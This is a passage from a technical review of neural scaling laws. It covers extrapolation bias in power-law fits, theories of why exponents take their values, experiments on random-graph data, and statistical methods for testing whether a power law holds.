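*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves this result for a quantity that grows: the effort needed to keep a model within a fixed safety target. That effort is summed over several types of risk, each with its own power law in model size. As size increases, the fastest-growing term makes up more of the total, so the local exponent rises and a power law fitted to small models under-predicts the effort at every larger size. In a simulation using exponents chosen for illustration, not measured, a fit to small sizes gave an exponent of 0.91, although the fastest-growing risk included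 in the fit had an exponent of 1.15.

The proof allows exponents of either sign, so it also covers a falling quantity such as loss. The fitted line again lies below the true curve at every larger size, which underestimates the work ahead when the quantity is safety effort but overestimates progress when it is loss.

As an example, take a loss above the floor with two parts, one that falls quickly and one that falls slowly:

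y = 0.9 x^(−0.3) + 0.1 x^(−0.05)

The table compares it with the straight line that best fits its values at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. That line has an exponent of 0.245.

| x | True y | Straight-line fit | Share from the slow part | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 10% | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 17% | 0.259 |
| 100 | 0.306 | 0.315 | 26% | 0.235 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 38% | 0.204 |
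| 1,000,000 (outside the fit) | 0.064 | 0.033 | 78% | 0.105 |

The line has an R² of 0.998 and is within about 3% of each of the four fitted points. At x = 1,000,000 it predicts only half the true value. It reaches 0.064 at about x = 65,000, which understates the scale needed to reach that value by a factor of 15. The slow part has little effect on the slope in the smallest run, where it makes up only a tenth of the total, but it makes up more than three quarters at the forecast scale.

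Kazdan and colleagues give the same warning about repeated attempts. If the failure rate after k attempts is A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B and α larger than β, a fit to the first few attempts mostly reflects the first term, but the second term determines the failure rate after many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that pretraining loss may also be a sum of many terms that decay at different rates. If so, loss approximately follows a power law only once compute is large enough for one term to dominate the change in loss. That would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of a fit, though this helps only if the remaining runs are large enough. In the example above, the slope is still falling at x = 1,000,000. Their formula also allows for terms that fall more slowly than any power of compute, which could be mistaken for a floor.

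The convexity result assumes that every part is a pure power law with a fixed positive weight. Canale notes that parts that saturate or disappear at scale can reverse the direction of the error. For example, a sum that includes exponentials can steepen once the slower-falling terms have become negligible.

### When an aggregate law breaks

An aggregate power law can still be real when the individual curves have other shapes. Predicting how many of a set of problems a model will solve in 1,000 attempts requires the average, whatever the individual curves look like. Likewise, a law for average loss describes the quantity the developer measures. But it is a mistake to read the aggregate curve as a description of each part, as critics of the power law of practice argued.

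Still, the exponent depends on the mix of tasks. If the test text in the two-part example contained twice as much of the slow part, 20% instead of 10% at x = 1, the local slope at x = 1,000 would be 0.154 instead of 0.204 for the same models. The slope of benchmark scores plotted against training compute also depends on the mix of tasks in the benchmark.

The mix of task difficulties may be the main reason for the straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the spread of difficulty needed for a power law comes partly from benchmark designers, who try to avoid problems that are all too easy or all too hard. They also suspect a selection effect, because researchers find power laws more interesting than other curves. Results on a new benchmark with a different spread of difficulty may follow a power law with a different exponent, or may not follow one.

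Training also changes the mix of difficulties, because a problem's difficulty depends on the model. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives this effect for a simple linear model. A poorly trained model misses many ordinary problems so consistently that they behave like very hard ones. More training data removes them from the hard tail, and the exponent for repeated attempts rises until only the intrinsically hard problems remain there. Levi found the same rise and levelling-off in a small experiment that trained a language model on between 10 and 6,309 solutions to school mathematics problems. The larger exponents of the larger Pythia models fit this account, though those models differ in size and not in the amount of training data. An exponent for repeated attempts measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the next model's exponent.

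Even with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the power law eventually fails if no problem's success probability is below some minimum above zero. When success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). If they are spread evenly between 0.001 and 1 instead, the share after 100 attempts is only about 10% lower than 1/(k + 1), which is easy to miss on a log-log plot. After 10,000 attempts it is about 22,000 times lower, because hardly any problems are left to slow the decline.

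Every real benchmark reaches such an end because it has finitely many problems. If the model can solve all of them, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the failures and the curve becomes exponential. If some are impossible, the curve levels off at their share of the benchmark. Brown and colleagues saw it level off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where one wrong answer in the key kept Llama 3 70B from reaching 100%.

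## Theories that derive a power law, and what a fit says about them

If loss does follow a power law across the observed runs, a theory of why it does could predict where the law ends and what would change its exponent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three theories for the case most relevant to large models, in which one resource, such as model size, is scarce and the rest are plentiful. The best-known theories all trace the exponent to some property of the training data.

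### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, begins with a problem about approximating functions. Take a smooth function of d variables, each running from 0 to 1, and cut its domain into N small cubes of side s. Filling the domain takes N = s^(−d) cubes, so s = N^(−1/d). Now approximate the function inside each cube by a linear one. The error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, so

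L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Each cube needs a fixed number of parameters, so N can also stand for model size. The amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its floor has the same exponent, because it also grows as the square of a small error. The theory uses linear pieces because networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, compute piecewise linear functions.

Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a trained network maps its data onto a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension that keeps only the information the task requires. The d in the formula is the dimension of that surface. They don't use the dimension of the raw data because text and images have thousands or millions of dimensions, which would make the exponent practically zero.

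Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the loss again falls roughly as D^(−4/d). They also described a simpler case, in which model size stays fixed while the data increase. The gap between the loss and its limit for that size then eventually shrinks as 1/D, whatever the data are, because the variance from random sampling is proportional to 1/D. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls an exponent of 1 "trivial scaling".

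Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula on artificial data whose dimension they controlled. A random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 input features labelled the data, and "student" networks of many sizes were trained to imitate the teacher. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last layer, and the estimate was almost exactly 4/α.

The match is much worse for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 gives 4/α ≈ 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This is still consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and a network can learn faster when the function has special structure. The language result is therefore a weak test. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 gives 4/α ≈ 12, so a dimension of 90 satisfies that limit even more easily.

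The theory does offer an explanation for why the straight stretch is so long. Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters. With d = 53, the six orders of magnitude in Kaplan's model sizes shrink each side by only about 23%, and so small a change in resolution would be unlikely to reveal a break. Six orders of magnitude are therefore a weaker test than they appear to be.

### The spectrum of the data

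Another derivation starts from linear models. The variation in a data set can be divided into independent directions, ranked by how much variance each one accounts for. The list of these variances is the spectrum, and it often falls roughly as a power of rank:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+a))

A linear model with P suitable features can capture roughly the P largest directions. Its loss comes from the rest, which add up to

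Σ i^(−(1+a)) over i > P ≈ P^(−a)/a

so the loss falls as P^(−a). Bahri and colleagues argue that D training examples limit a model with plentiful features in the same way, which gives the data exponent the same value, a. They found this behaviour in linear models trained on features of handwritten digits.

This account overlaps with the previous one. When the features vary smoothly over a manifold of dimension d, a is proportional to 1/d, so a low-dimensional manifold is one possible reason for a power-law spectrum.

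The derivation also covers extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. Real networks usually learn new features, so their exponents can differ from the derived ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) call the structure of the data a leading hypothesis about the origin of scaling laws in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, but note that exponents also depend on feature learning and data preprocessing.

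### Skills learned in order of frequency

In the third account, a model learns by collecting separate pieces of knowledge. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls these pieces quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a basic skill, such as continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or does not.

Suppose that the k-th most common skill matters for a share p_k of all examples, with

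p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and that every missing skill costs the same amount of loss when it is needed. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has an excess loss proportional to the share of examples that need one of the others:

Σ k^(−(α+1)) over k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

For data, suppose that a model learns a skill once it has seen τ examples of it. Among D examples, skill k appears about D p_k times, so the rarest skill learned satisfies D p_n = τ. Since p_n ∝ n^(−(α+1)), this gives

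n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

and putting this into n^(−α) gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 1, a model trained on a hundred times as much data learns ten times as many skills and has a tenth of the excess loss, so the data exponent is 1/2. Marcus Hutter had derived the same exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), for a learner that needs to see each feature only once.

The power law in the frequencies is essential here. If there are K equally common skills and one example is enough to learn each, the expected share still missing after D examples is

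(1 − 1/K)^D ≈ e^(−D/K)

which is the same exponential decay as for repeated attempts at a single problem. With power-law frequencies there are always rarer skills left to learn, which keeps the curve from dropping away like this.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to compute, defined as training time multiplied by model size. Learning N skills requires training time proportional to N^(α+1) and model size proportional to N, so compute grows as N^(α+2). The lowest loss achievable with compute C therefore falls as C^(−α/(α+2)).

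To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 small tasks with α = 0.4. Each task is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The network learned each task rather suddenly, and the average loss fell smoothly along a power law, as the theory predicts. The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the formula gives 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because rarity slowed learning less than expected. Even a researcher who knew the mechanism and applied the formula in reverse to 0.45 would get an α of 0.82, about twice its true value.

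The evidence from language is much more tentative. Michaud and colleagues found that loss in the Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, after they left out the largest model because it did not fit. Under the theory, skill frequencies should then fall as rank to the power −1.083. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how the loss on each one depended on the model's parameters and treated each group as a skill. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial tasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that adding a floor to the fit nearly doubles the Pythia exponent, which would change the predicted slope to about −1.16. The measured slope is compatible with either prediction, so it does little to confirm the theory.

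On most tokens, Pythia's loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which is also a difficulty for the assumption that skills are all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues can explain this pattern by assuming that most tokens draw on many skills, but they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process may be the simpler explanation.

### Power-law scaling without power-law data

If power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, they should disappear when the data has none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training transformers on random walks on graphs. Each step of a walk goes to a neighbouring node chosen at random, and the transformer has to predict the next node from the walk so far. Their main Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every possible pair of nodes has the same chance of being joined by an edge, had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, or about 13 neighbours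 per node. Neither the number of neighbours nor the transition probabilities follow a power law.

The experiments used two-layer transformers of different widths, trained on 50-step walks that each model saw only once. Each combination of model size and amount of data was tried with 14 learning rates and three random starts, and the best loss was kept. These losses followed a power law with a floor, with an average exponent of 1.028 for model size and 0.749 for data.

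They then used data that was progressively closer to real language. The simplest version was a list of which token follows which in educational web pages, with about 50,000 tokens and 33 million pairs. The next two were text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and the last was the web text itself. The table gives the average exponents, all for two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
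|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.665 | 0.684 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | 1.028 | 0.749 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.443 | 1.361 |
| Graph with power-law numbers of neighbours, 8,192 nodes | 0.815 | 0.735 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.977 | 0.547 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.550 | 0.467 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.497 | 0.463 |
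| Web text | 0.501 | 0.408 |

Barkeshli and colleagues say the model-size exponent rises monotonically as the language becomes simpler. In these runs, which used the same settings for all four kinds of language data, almost all of the rise comes at the last step, from one-layer text to pairs of tokens. The exponents for web text and two-layer text differ by far less than the scatter among individual fits. The data exponent changes less, staying between about 0.4 and 0.55.

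The experiments show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. When the data does contain one, in the graph whose numbers of neighbours follow a power law, the exponents are not very different from those of the random graph of similar size.

They are also hard to reconcile with all-or-nothing skills. In an unbiased walk on such a graph, every one of the 106,584 possible transitions (two for each edge) is equally common. If the network learned each transition completely after a fixed number of examples, the loss should fall almost exponentially with data. A more natural explanation is that the network improves its estimates of the transition probabilities little by little. Barkeshli and colleagues work out what happens if a program simply counts. For a choice among V outcomes, its average excess loss is about

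(V − 1)/(2D)

For a six-sided die, that is 0.025 nats after 100 rolls and 0.0025 after 1,000. This decline has the trivial exponent of 1, which requires no special structure in the data.

Counting does not fully explain the results, because some of the measured data exponents are above 1 and others are below it. It also does not explain the effect of model size. Loss fell as models grew even when the number of training steps was fixed, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models make good solutions easier for the optimizer to find. They add that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size, since small models often fail because they train poorly rather than because they lack capacity.

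The power laws in real text may still cause the power law in language-model loss. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity even when the data contain none. They think the manifold theory does not apply to walks on a graph, because discrete nodes have no obvious manifold. That objection is not conclusive, because Sharma and Kaplan measure the dimension inside the trained network, not in the raw data. The exponents are also somewhat uncertain, because they changed with the range of runs included in the fit, and the random-graph results depended on careful tuning.

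*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) supports the main conclusion with a theoretical result about artificial data built from nested rules, in which large features consist of smaller ones. When a model learns to predict the next token, its loss follows a power law in the amount of data even if all features are equally common. Making the feature frequencies follow a power law doesn't change the long-run exponent. In classification, however, it turns an S-shaped learning curve into a power law.

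### Why the curve does not identify the mechanism

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, makes the general argument. Dmitry Novikov, who directs the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, considers a learner that meets situations one at a time and masters each the first time it occurs. If situation k has probability p_k, the chance that the next situation is still unmastered after D of them is

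x(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D ≈ Σ p_k e^(−p_k D)

Equal probabilities give an exponential. Probabilities that fall as k^(−(1+β)) give a power law with exponent β/(1+β), the same result as for skills.

He then turns to a learner with a fixed set of examples that improves by repeated small adjustments of size η. Near the best solution, its error splits into independent components, each shrinking exponentially at a rate set by a number λᵢ from the spectrum. If each component starts in proportion to λᵢ, the error after t steps is proportional to

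Σ λᵢ e^(−2ηλᵢt)

This is the same sum with its variables reinterpreted, so a power-law spectrum again produces a power-law curve with exponent β/(1+β), although one learner is limited by examples and the other only by computing time. Averaging exponential curves with suitably spread rates is a third way to produce a power law, as with repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Novikov concludes that we cannot infer a system's internal structure from its observed learning curve.

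The conclusion is hard to dispute for the two sums above. Novikov also makes a bolder claim, that the shape of a curve mainly reflects the environment, but his own special cases count against it. When all situations are equally common, the curve is exponential if the learner's chance of mastering a new one stays constant, and a power law if that chance falls in a suitable way as the learner improves. So a power law is not reliable evidence about the environment either.

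Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out generalization, the ability to handle new situations because they resemble familiar ones. This omission matters if the model is meant to describe neural networks, but much less for his negative conclusion, which requires only that a few mechanisms produce the same curve.

Measuring the exponents for both model size and data on the same models is more informative than measuring one, because the theories relate them differently. In their simplest forms, the dimension and spectrum accounts predict that the two are equal, whereas the skills account predicts that a model-size exponent of α comes with a smaller data exponent, α/(α+1). The next table applies both predictions to published fits for language.

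| Fit | Exponent for model size (also the data exponent if the two are equal) | Data exponent predicted by the skills account | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, no floor | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original constants | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, re-fit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Barkeshli, standard parameterization | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Barkeshli, maximal update parameterization | 0.501 | 0.334 | 0.408 |

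Michaud and colleagues noticed that the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their own prediction than to equality, but they judged the published exponents too messy to support or contradict their model. In the re-fit, the exponents are closer to equality than to the prediction. In Barkeshli's runs with the standard parameterization, the data exponent is well above both predictions. With the maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width, the data exponent falls between the two.

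Some researchers nevertheless infer a mechanism from fitted exponents. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in a family of chemistry models called MIST. It concludes from the first exponent that the models are in the regime of trivial scaling with respect to size, and from the second that the data have an effective dimension of at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4. But Barkeshli's transformers had almost the same exponents, 0.977 and 0.547, after training on a table of token pairs with no obvious manifold. Both conclusions about MIST may still be right, but an independent measurement of the dimension, like Sharma and Kaplan's, would be much better evidence than the exponent.

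### When the law would end

The accounts agree within the observed range because each one aims to explain the same straight line. They differ on what happens beyond it.

In the dimension account, the power law ends at the floor, or earlier if the data run out and the model overfits. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the manifold could be shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others. Small models would not resolve the thin directions, so runs on them would not show that the exponent drops at larger sizes. If there were 12 broad directions and 12 thin ones, the exponent would be about 4/12, or 0.33, until the cells became smaller than the pancake's thickness, and would then drop towards 4/24, or 0.17.

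In the skills account, progress stops when no skills are left. Take a true floor of 1.7 and a stock of 10,000 skills with α = 0.3, so that a model with n of them has a loss of about

L = 1.7 + 1.3 (n^(−0.3) − 10,000^(−0.3)) = 1.618 + 1.3 n^(−0.3)

Up to n = 10,000, this is exactly a power law with a floor, but the floor is too low. A forecaster would estimate it at 1.62 and expect a loss of 1.64 from a model large enough for a million skills. The loss would instead reach 1.70 at 10,000 skills and stay there. Before that point, the loss would not depart from the fitted curve, because the fitted floor absorbs the effect of the limited number of skills.

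In another account, the exponent comes from the training procedure. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, studied a one-layer classifier that learns from random inputs with no special structure in their spectrum and one correct label each. As the classifier improves, its outputs grow more confident by a factor m, and only inputs within a distance of about 1/m of a boundary between classes still affect it. The share of such inputs and the amount each one increases m are both proportional to 1/m, so m grows at a rate proportional to 1/m². This gives m ∝ t^(1/3), where t is training time, and the loss falls as 1/m, or t^(−1/3). Kühn and colleagues warn that uncertain labels, such as the next token in text, can hide the effect.

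| Account | What sets the exponent | What ends or bends the law | What would change the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | The dimension of the manifold | Thin extra dimensions, overfitting, the floor | Data or an architecture that gives a manifold of another dimension |
| Spectrum | How fast the spectrum falls | The end of the spectrum's power-law stretch | Different inputs, or new features learned in training |
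| Skills | How fast frequencies fall with rank | A finite stock of skills | A different mix of training data |
| Boundary layer | The loss function and learning rate | Uncertain labels | A different learning-rate schedule |

The skills and dimension accounts differ on how a new architecture could change the line. If the architecture halves the number of parameters needed per skill, the skills account predicts a lower line with the same slope, a one-time gain equal to doubling the model's size. If it maps the data onto a manifold of lower dimension, the dimension account predicts a steeper line and a gain that keeps growing with scale. The original fit can't show which change to expect, because all its runs used the old architecture.

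### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Telling these theories apart requires experiments that change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed. Sharma and Kaplan did this by varying the dimension of their artificial data, and Barkeshli and colleagues by removing the power laws from theirs.

Bahri and colleagues changed the labels and the inputs of image data sets separately. Merging categories did not change the exponent, but using different images or adding noise to the images had a strong effect on it. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs, which is consistent with both the dimension and the spectrum accounts and so does not help to choose between them. Their measurements of dimension did not settle the question either, because dimension was clearly related to the exponent for artificial data but not for standard image data sets.

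Changing the proportions of the training data would be a sharper test. A laboratory could train two ladders on the same kinds of text, one with the natural frequencies and one with rare material made much more common, and test both on natural text. The skills account predicts that the data exponents would differ, and that if all skills were equally common, the curve would be exponential instead of a power law. The dimension account predicts little change, because the same kinds of text should occupy the same manifold in either ladder. Michaud and colleagues varied the frequencies in their artificial tasks, and the exponents changed, but again not by the predicted amounts.

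The network's parameterization may also affect the exponent. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer runs on web text, the exponent for model size was 0.354 with the standard parameterization and 0.501 with the maximal update version. The batch size and the length of the text passages also changed, so the difference may not be due to the parameterization. If a controlled experiment confirmed that it is, that would be evidence against any theory in which the data alone determine the exponent.

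The boundary-layer account predicts how the learning-rate schedule changes two exponents. If the rate falls as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the exponent for the loss should drop from 1/3 to (1 − γ)/3, while the exponent for the share of wrong answers should rise from 1/3 to (2 + γ)/6. With γ = 0.5, those are 0.17 and 0.42. Simulations by Kühn and colleagues support their theory for the simple classifier. They also found that the largest Pythia model's error in predicting the next token fell during training with an exponent compatible with 1/3. That is only one exponent from one model, and other mechanisms could produce it. A much stronger test would be to retrain such a model with a different schedule and see whether the two exponents move apart.

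## Tests that go beyond straightness

A scaling ladder allows much stronger tests of a power law than looking at the plot, even if nobody knows why the loss falls. Few researchers had run such tests by 2021. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed work on curves that plot a model's error against the amount of training data. Most of the deep-learning studies they covered did not run statistical tests or compare the power law with other formulas, so Viering and Loog considered it only a good candidate.

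Outsiders often cannot check a fit themselves. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantified a law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 shared scores or model checkpoints. Many papers did not give the number of data points behind each fit. Among those that did, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred and was usually below 50.

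### Looking for a bend inside the ladder

Suppose seven runs cover three decades of compute at half-decade steps, and the excess loss y follows the log-quadratic curve from the earlier example, log₁₀ y = −0.15u − 0.01u², where u is the logarithm of compute. The best straight line has a slope of 0.18. Without any noise, the runs look like this:

| u | Excess loss relative to the line | Local slope up to the next run |
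|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.8% | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 1 | +1.7% | 0.175 |
| 1.5 | +2.3% | 0.185 |
| 2 | +1.7% | 0.195 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 3 | −2.8% | |

The middle column contains the residuals. If the runs follow a power law and the researcher has subtracted the right floor, the residuals should scatter without a pattern. Here the runs fall below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, which means the curve steepens. The opposite pattern, as in the earlier example with a missing floor, means the curve flattens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for such trends before using a fit to allocate a larger budget.

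A pattern in the residuals can have more than one cause. A true power law produces the pattern in the table if the researcher sets the floor too high, and badly tuned runs at one end of the ladder can bend the plot in either direction. Noise can also hide a pattern. The residuals in the table are all below 3%, so a researcher needs to know how much the loss varies between repeats of the same run. Few ladders include repeats.

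Adding a quadratic term to the fit lets a researcher measure curvature instead of judging it by eye. The equation becomes log₁₀ y = a − su − cu², and a value of c clearly different from zero counts against the power law. With 2% noise in each excess loss, the seven runs give c = 0.010 with a standard error of about 0.004. This estimate is 2.7 standard errors from zero, just short of the 2.8 that the usual 5% test requires with so few runs. With 5% noise, c is only about one standard error from zero.

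The data behind the first of these results are compatible with any c between 0 and 0.02. At 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, the true excess loss could therefore be anywhere from the line's prediction down to about 40% of it, so it would be a mistake to report the result as "no significant curvature". The test also depends on the floor, and if applied to the raw loss, it will eventually reject every power law that has one.

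Local slopes help show where a curve bends, which a single quadratic term cannot do. Under a power law, the last column of the table would be constant apart from noise. But each slope depends on only two runs, and 2% noise in each run gives it an error of about 0.024, roughly half the drift from 0.155 to 0.205. Neighbouring slopes also share a run, so if one loss is too high, the slope before it looks too shallow and the slope after it too steep. This zigzag is easy to mistake for a break.

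Another check is to drop the smallest runs and refit. If the data follow a power law, the exponent should stay the same, within the error. In the example, the exponent is 0.180 for all seven runs, 0.190 without the two smallest and 0.200 without the four smallest. Its standard error also grows, from 0.003 to 0.005 to 0.012, so the drift becomes harder to distinguish from noise even as it gets larger.

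Dropping runs also makes a forecast more sensitive to errors in the remaining runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how much an error at one scale shifts a log-log extrapolation. The shift depends on how far that scale is from the centre of the ladder and how far the forecast reaches. In the seven-run ladder, a 1% error in the largest run shifts the forecast at 1,000 times that run's compute by 1.1%. With only the three largest runs left, the same error shifts it by 3.8%.

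Researchers can still have good reasons to leave out early data. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted scaling laws to losses recorded during training as well as at the end. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, the error in predicting the largest model's loss was above 15% when they used all the data and 4% to 10% when they ignored the first 10 billion tokens of each run. Loss often spikes early in training, so they had a reason for the cut besides the better result, unlike a researcher who keeps removing points until the exponent settles.

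### Comparison with rival curves

A formula with more adjustable constants nearly always fits better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each constant. For fits with normally distributed errors it is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of runs, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of constants, including the size of the noise. The formula with the lower AIC is preferable. For small samples, a version called AICc adds a further 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

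That correction matters a great deal for ladders. With seven runs, adding a floor to a power law improves the AICc only if it cuts the squared error more than sevenfold. With 50 runs, a cut of about 5% is enough. On a short ladder, the AICc can therefore favour a pure power law for text, even though text certainly has a floor.

If two formulas have the same number of constants, their AIC penalties are equal and only the squared errors affect the comparison. This was the case when Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law with an exponential. With ten runs, a fivefold difference in squared error, which is near the low end of what they usually found, gives an AIC difference of 16. A difference of 10 is usually considered decisive.

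The result is convincing, but the exponential was easy to rule out. On seven noise-free runs generated from L = 1.7 + 1.3 x^(−0.15), with x from 1 to 1,000, the best exponential with a floor is off by about 0.07 nats on average, or 3%. An exponential falls almost entirely within one or two decades of x, so it cannot fit a loss that keeps falling steadily over three. The best one here levels off at 2.26, above the losses of the two largest runs.

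A log-quadratic curve for the whole loss also has three constants, and it misses the same runs by only about 0.001 nats, which is too small an error to detect with any realistic ladder. But it predicts a loss of 1.96 at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 1.86, because it starts to rise again beyond x = 600,000. The fit gives no reason to reject this curve as a law of training, and we would reject it only because a loss that rises with scale is implausible.

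The stretched exponential is harder still to exclude, because it contains the power law as a limiting case. For an excess loss, it can take the form

y = exp(−(α/β)(x^β − 1))

The local slope is αx^β, and as β approaches zero the stretched exponential turns into the power law x^(−α). Results from a ladder can therefore never favour the power law over every stretched exponential, only show that β is small. Even with β = 0.05, the slope grows by 41% when x increases a thousandfold, which would be hard to measure on most ladders.

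Recent comparisons show that a power law outperforms an exponential more easily than it outperforms more flexible formulas. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) relates training time to the depth of reasoning a model learns. In all five settings, the power law had an AIC at least 13.9 lower than the exponential, the only alternative tested. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) examines how the influence of earlier text fades with distance. It doesn't compare models of increasing scale, but it also has to determine whether a power law fits better than other curves. It tests five formulas on ten collections of language. The power law fit best in eight, a stretched exponential in one, a log-quadratic in one, and the exponential in none. The two collections where the power law didn't fit best were close to ties, with margins of less than 2 points of AICc.

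A stretched exponential sometimes fits better than a power law as part of a scaling law. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents a law called Farseer, in which the effect of more data depends on model size. The researchers tried several formulas for that dependence. Two stretched exponentials gave a fitting error of 0.1125, compared with 0.1322 for two power laws.

The best-fitting formula also depends on the length of the run. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compares growth curves from small artificial systems that discover equations. Among 213 short runs, a stretched exponential fitted best by AIC in 49% and a power law in 16%. A saturating power law fitted best in all five long runs. When the researchers extrapolated the artificial data, however, a pure power law gave the best forecasts, so the formula that best fits the observed points may not forecast best.

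A power law does not always best describe how older machine-learning methods improve with more data. In one study that Viering and Loog reviewed, at least one candidate formula fitted the learning curve well on 86 of 121 data sets. An exponential with a floor was best on 64 of those and a power law with a floor on 13. In the largest study, formulas with four constants often fitted about equally well, but given enough data, a stretched exponential and a logistic-type curve fitted better than the four-constant power law.

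Since 2021, the power law has gained much better support as an approximation for the loss of neural networks. Researchers routinely test competing formulas on held-out runs, as Bryant and Liu did on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets. Some use formal criteria. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026), for example, uses AICc to choose among a power law, a power law with a floor and two smoothly broken forms. But these comparisons have rarely singled out the power law as the exact form. Broken power laws and other bent curves have often predicted better, and many papers still compare the power law only with an exponential, or test no alternative.

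### What cross-validation misses

Cross-validation compares formulas without penalizing them for extra constants. The researcher leaves out some runs, fits each formula to the rest and compares the errors on the runs left out. If a bent curve consistently predicts those runs better, that counts against the power law.

The choice of which runs to leave out of a fit determines what the test measures. Leaving out random runs, or one budget in the middle of a ladder, tests how well a formula fills gaps. *Meta Models* (2026) reports errors for both gap-filling and extrapolation on Delphi, the Marin project's ladder. It fitted a Chinchilla law to Delphi's 81 smaller runs, then used TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables, to correct the law's errors. The average error was 0.0044 nats when it left out one budget at a time. For a run with 333 times the largest budget in the fit,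 the error was 0.032 nats, about seven times as much.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a smaller gap. A law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters had a typical error of about 5% on those models and 8% on models 2 to 20 times larger, some of which trained on the same text up to 64 times. The paper calls this a clean transfer across sizes. That seems generous, because an 8% error is large compared with the 11% drop in loss that Kaplan's law predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

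Choshen and colleagues found that a single unusual model could distort a fit, and that cross-validation, which leaves out runs in turn, did not identify that model. They recommend training more models of different sizes, with five as a safe minimum, rather than using the whole budget on a few large ones.

### Forecasts of larger runs

The most demanding ordinary check is to fit the law to small runs, write down a prediction for a much larger run, and then train it. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should judge scaling laws by how well they extrapolate instead of reporting the best-fitting constants. A prediction error well beyond the noise and the uncertainty of the fit counts against the law, the training recipe, or both.

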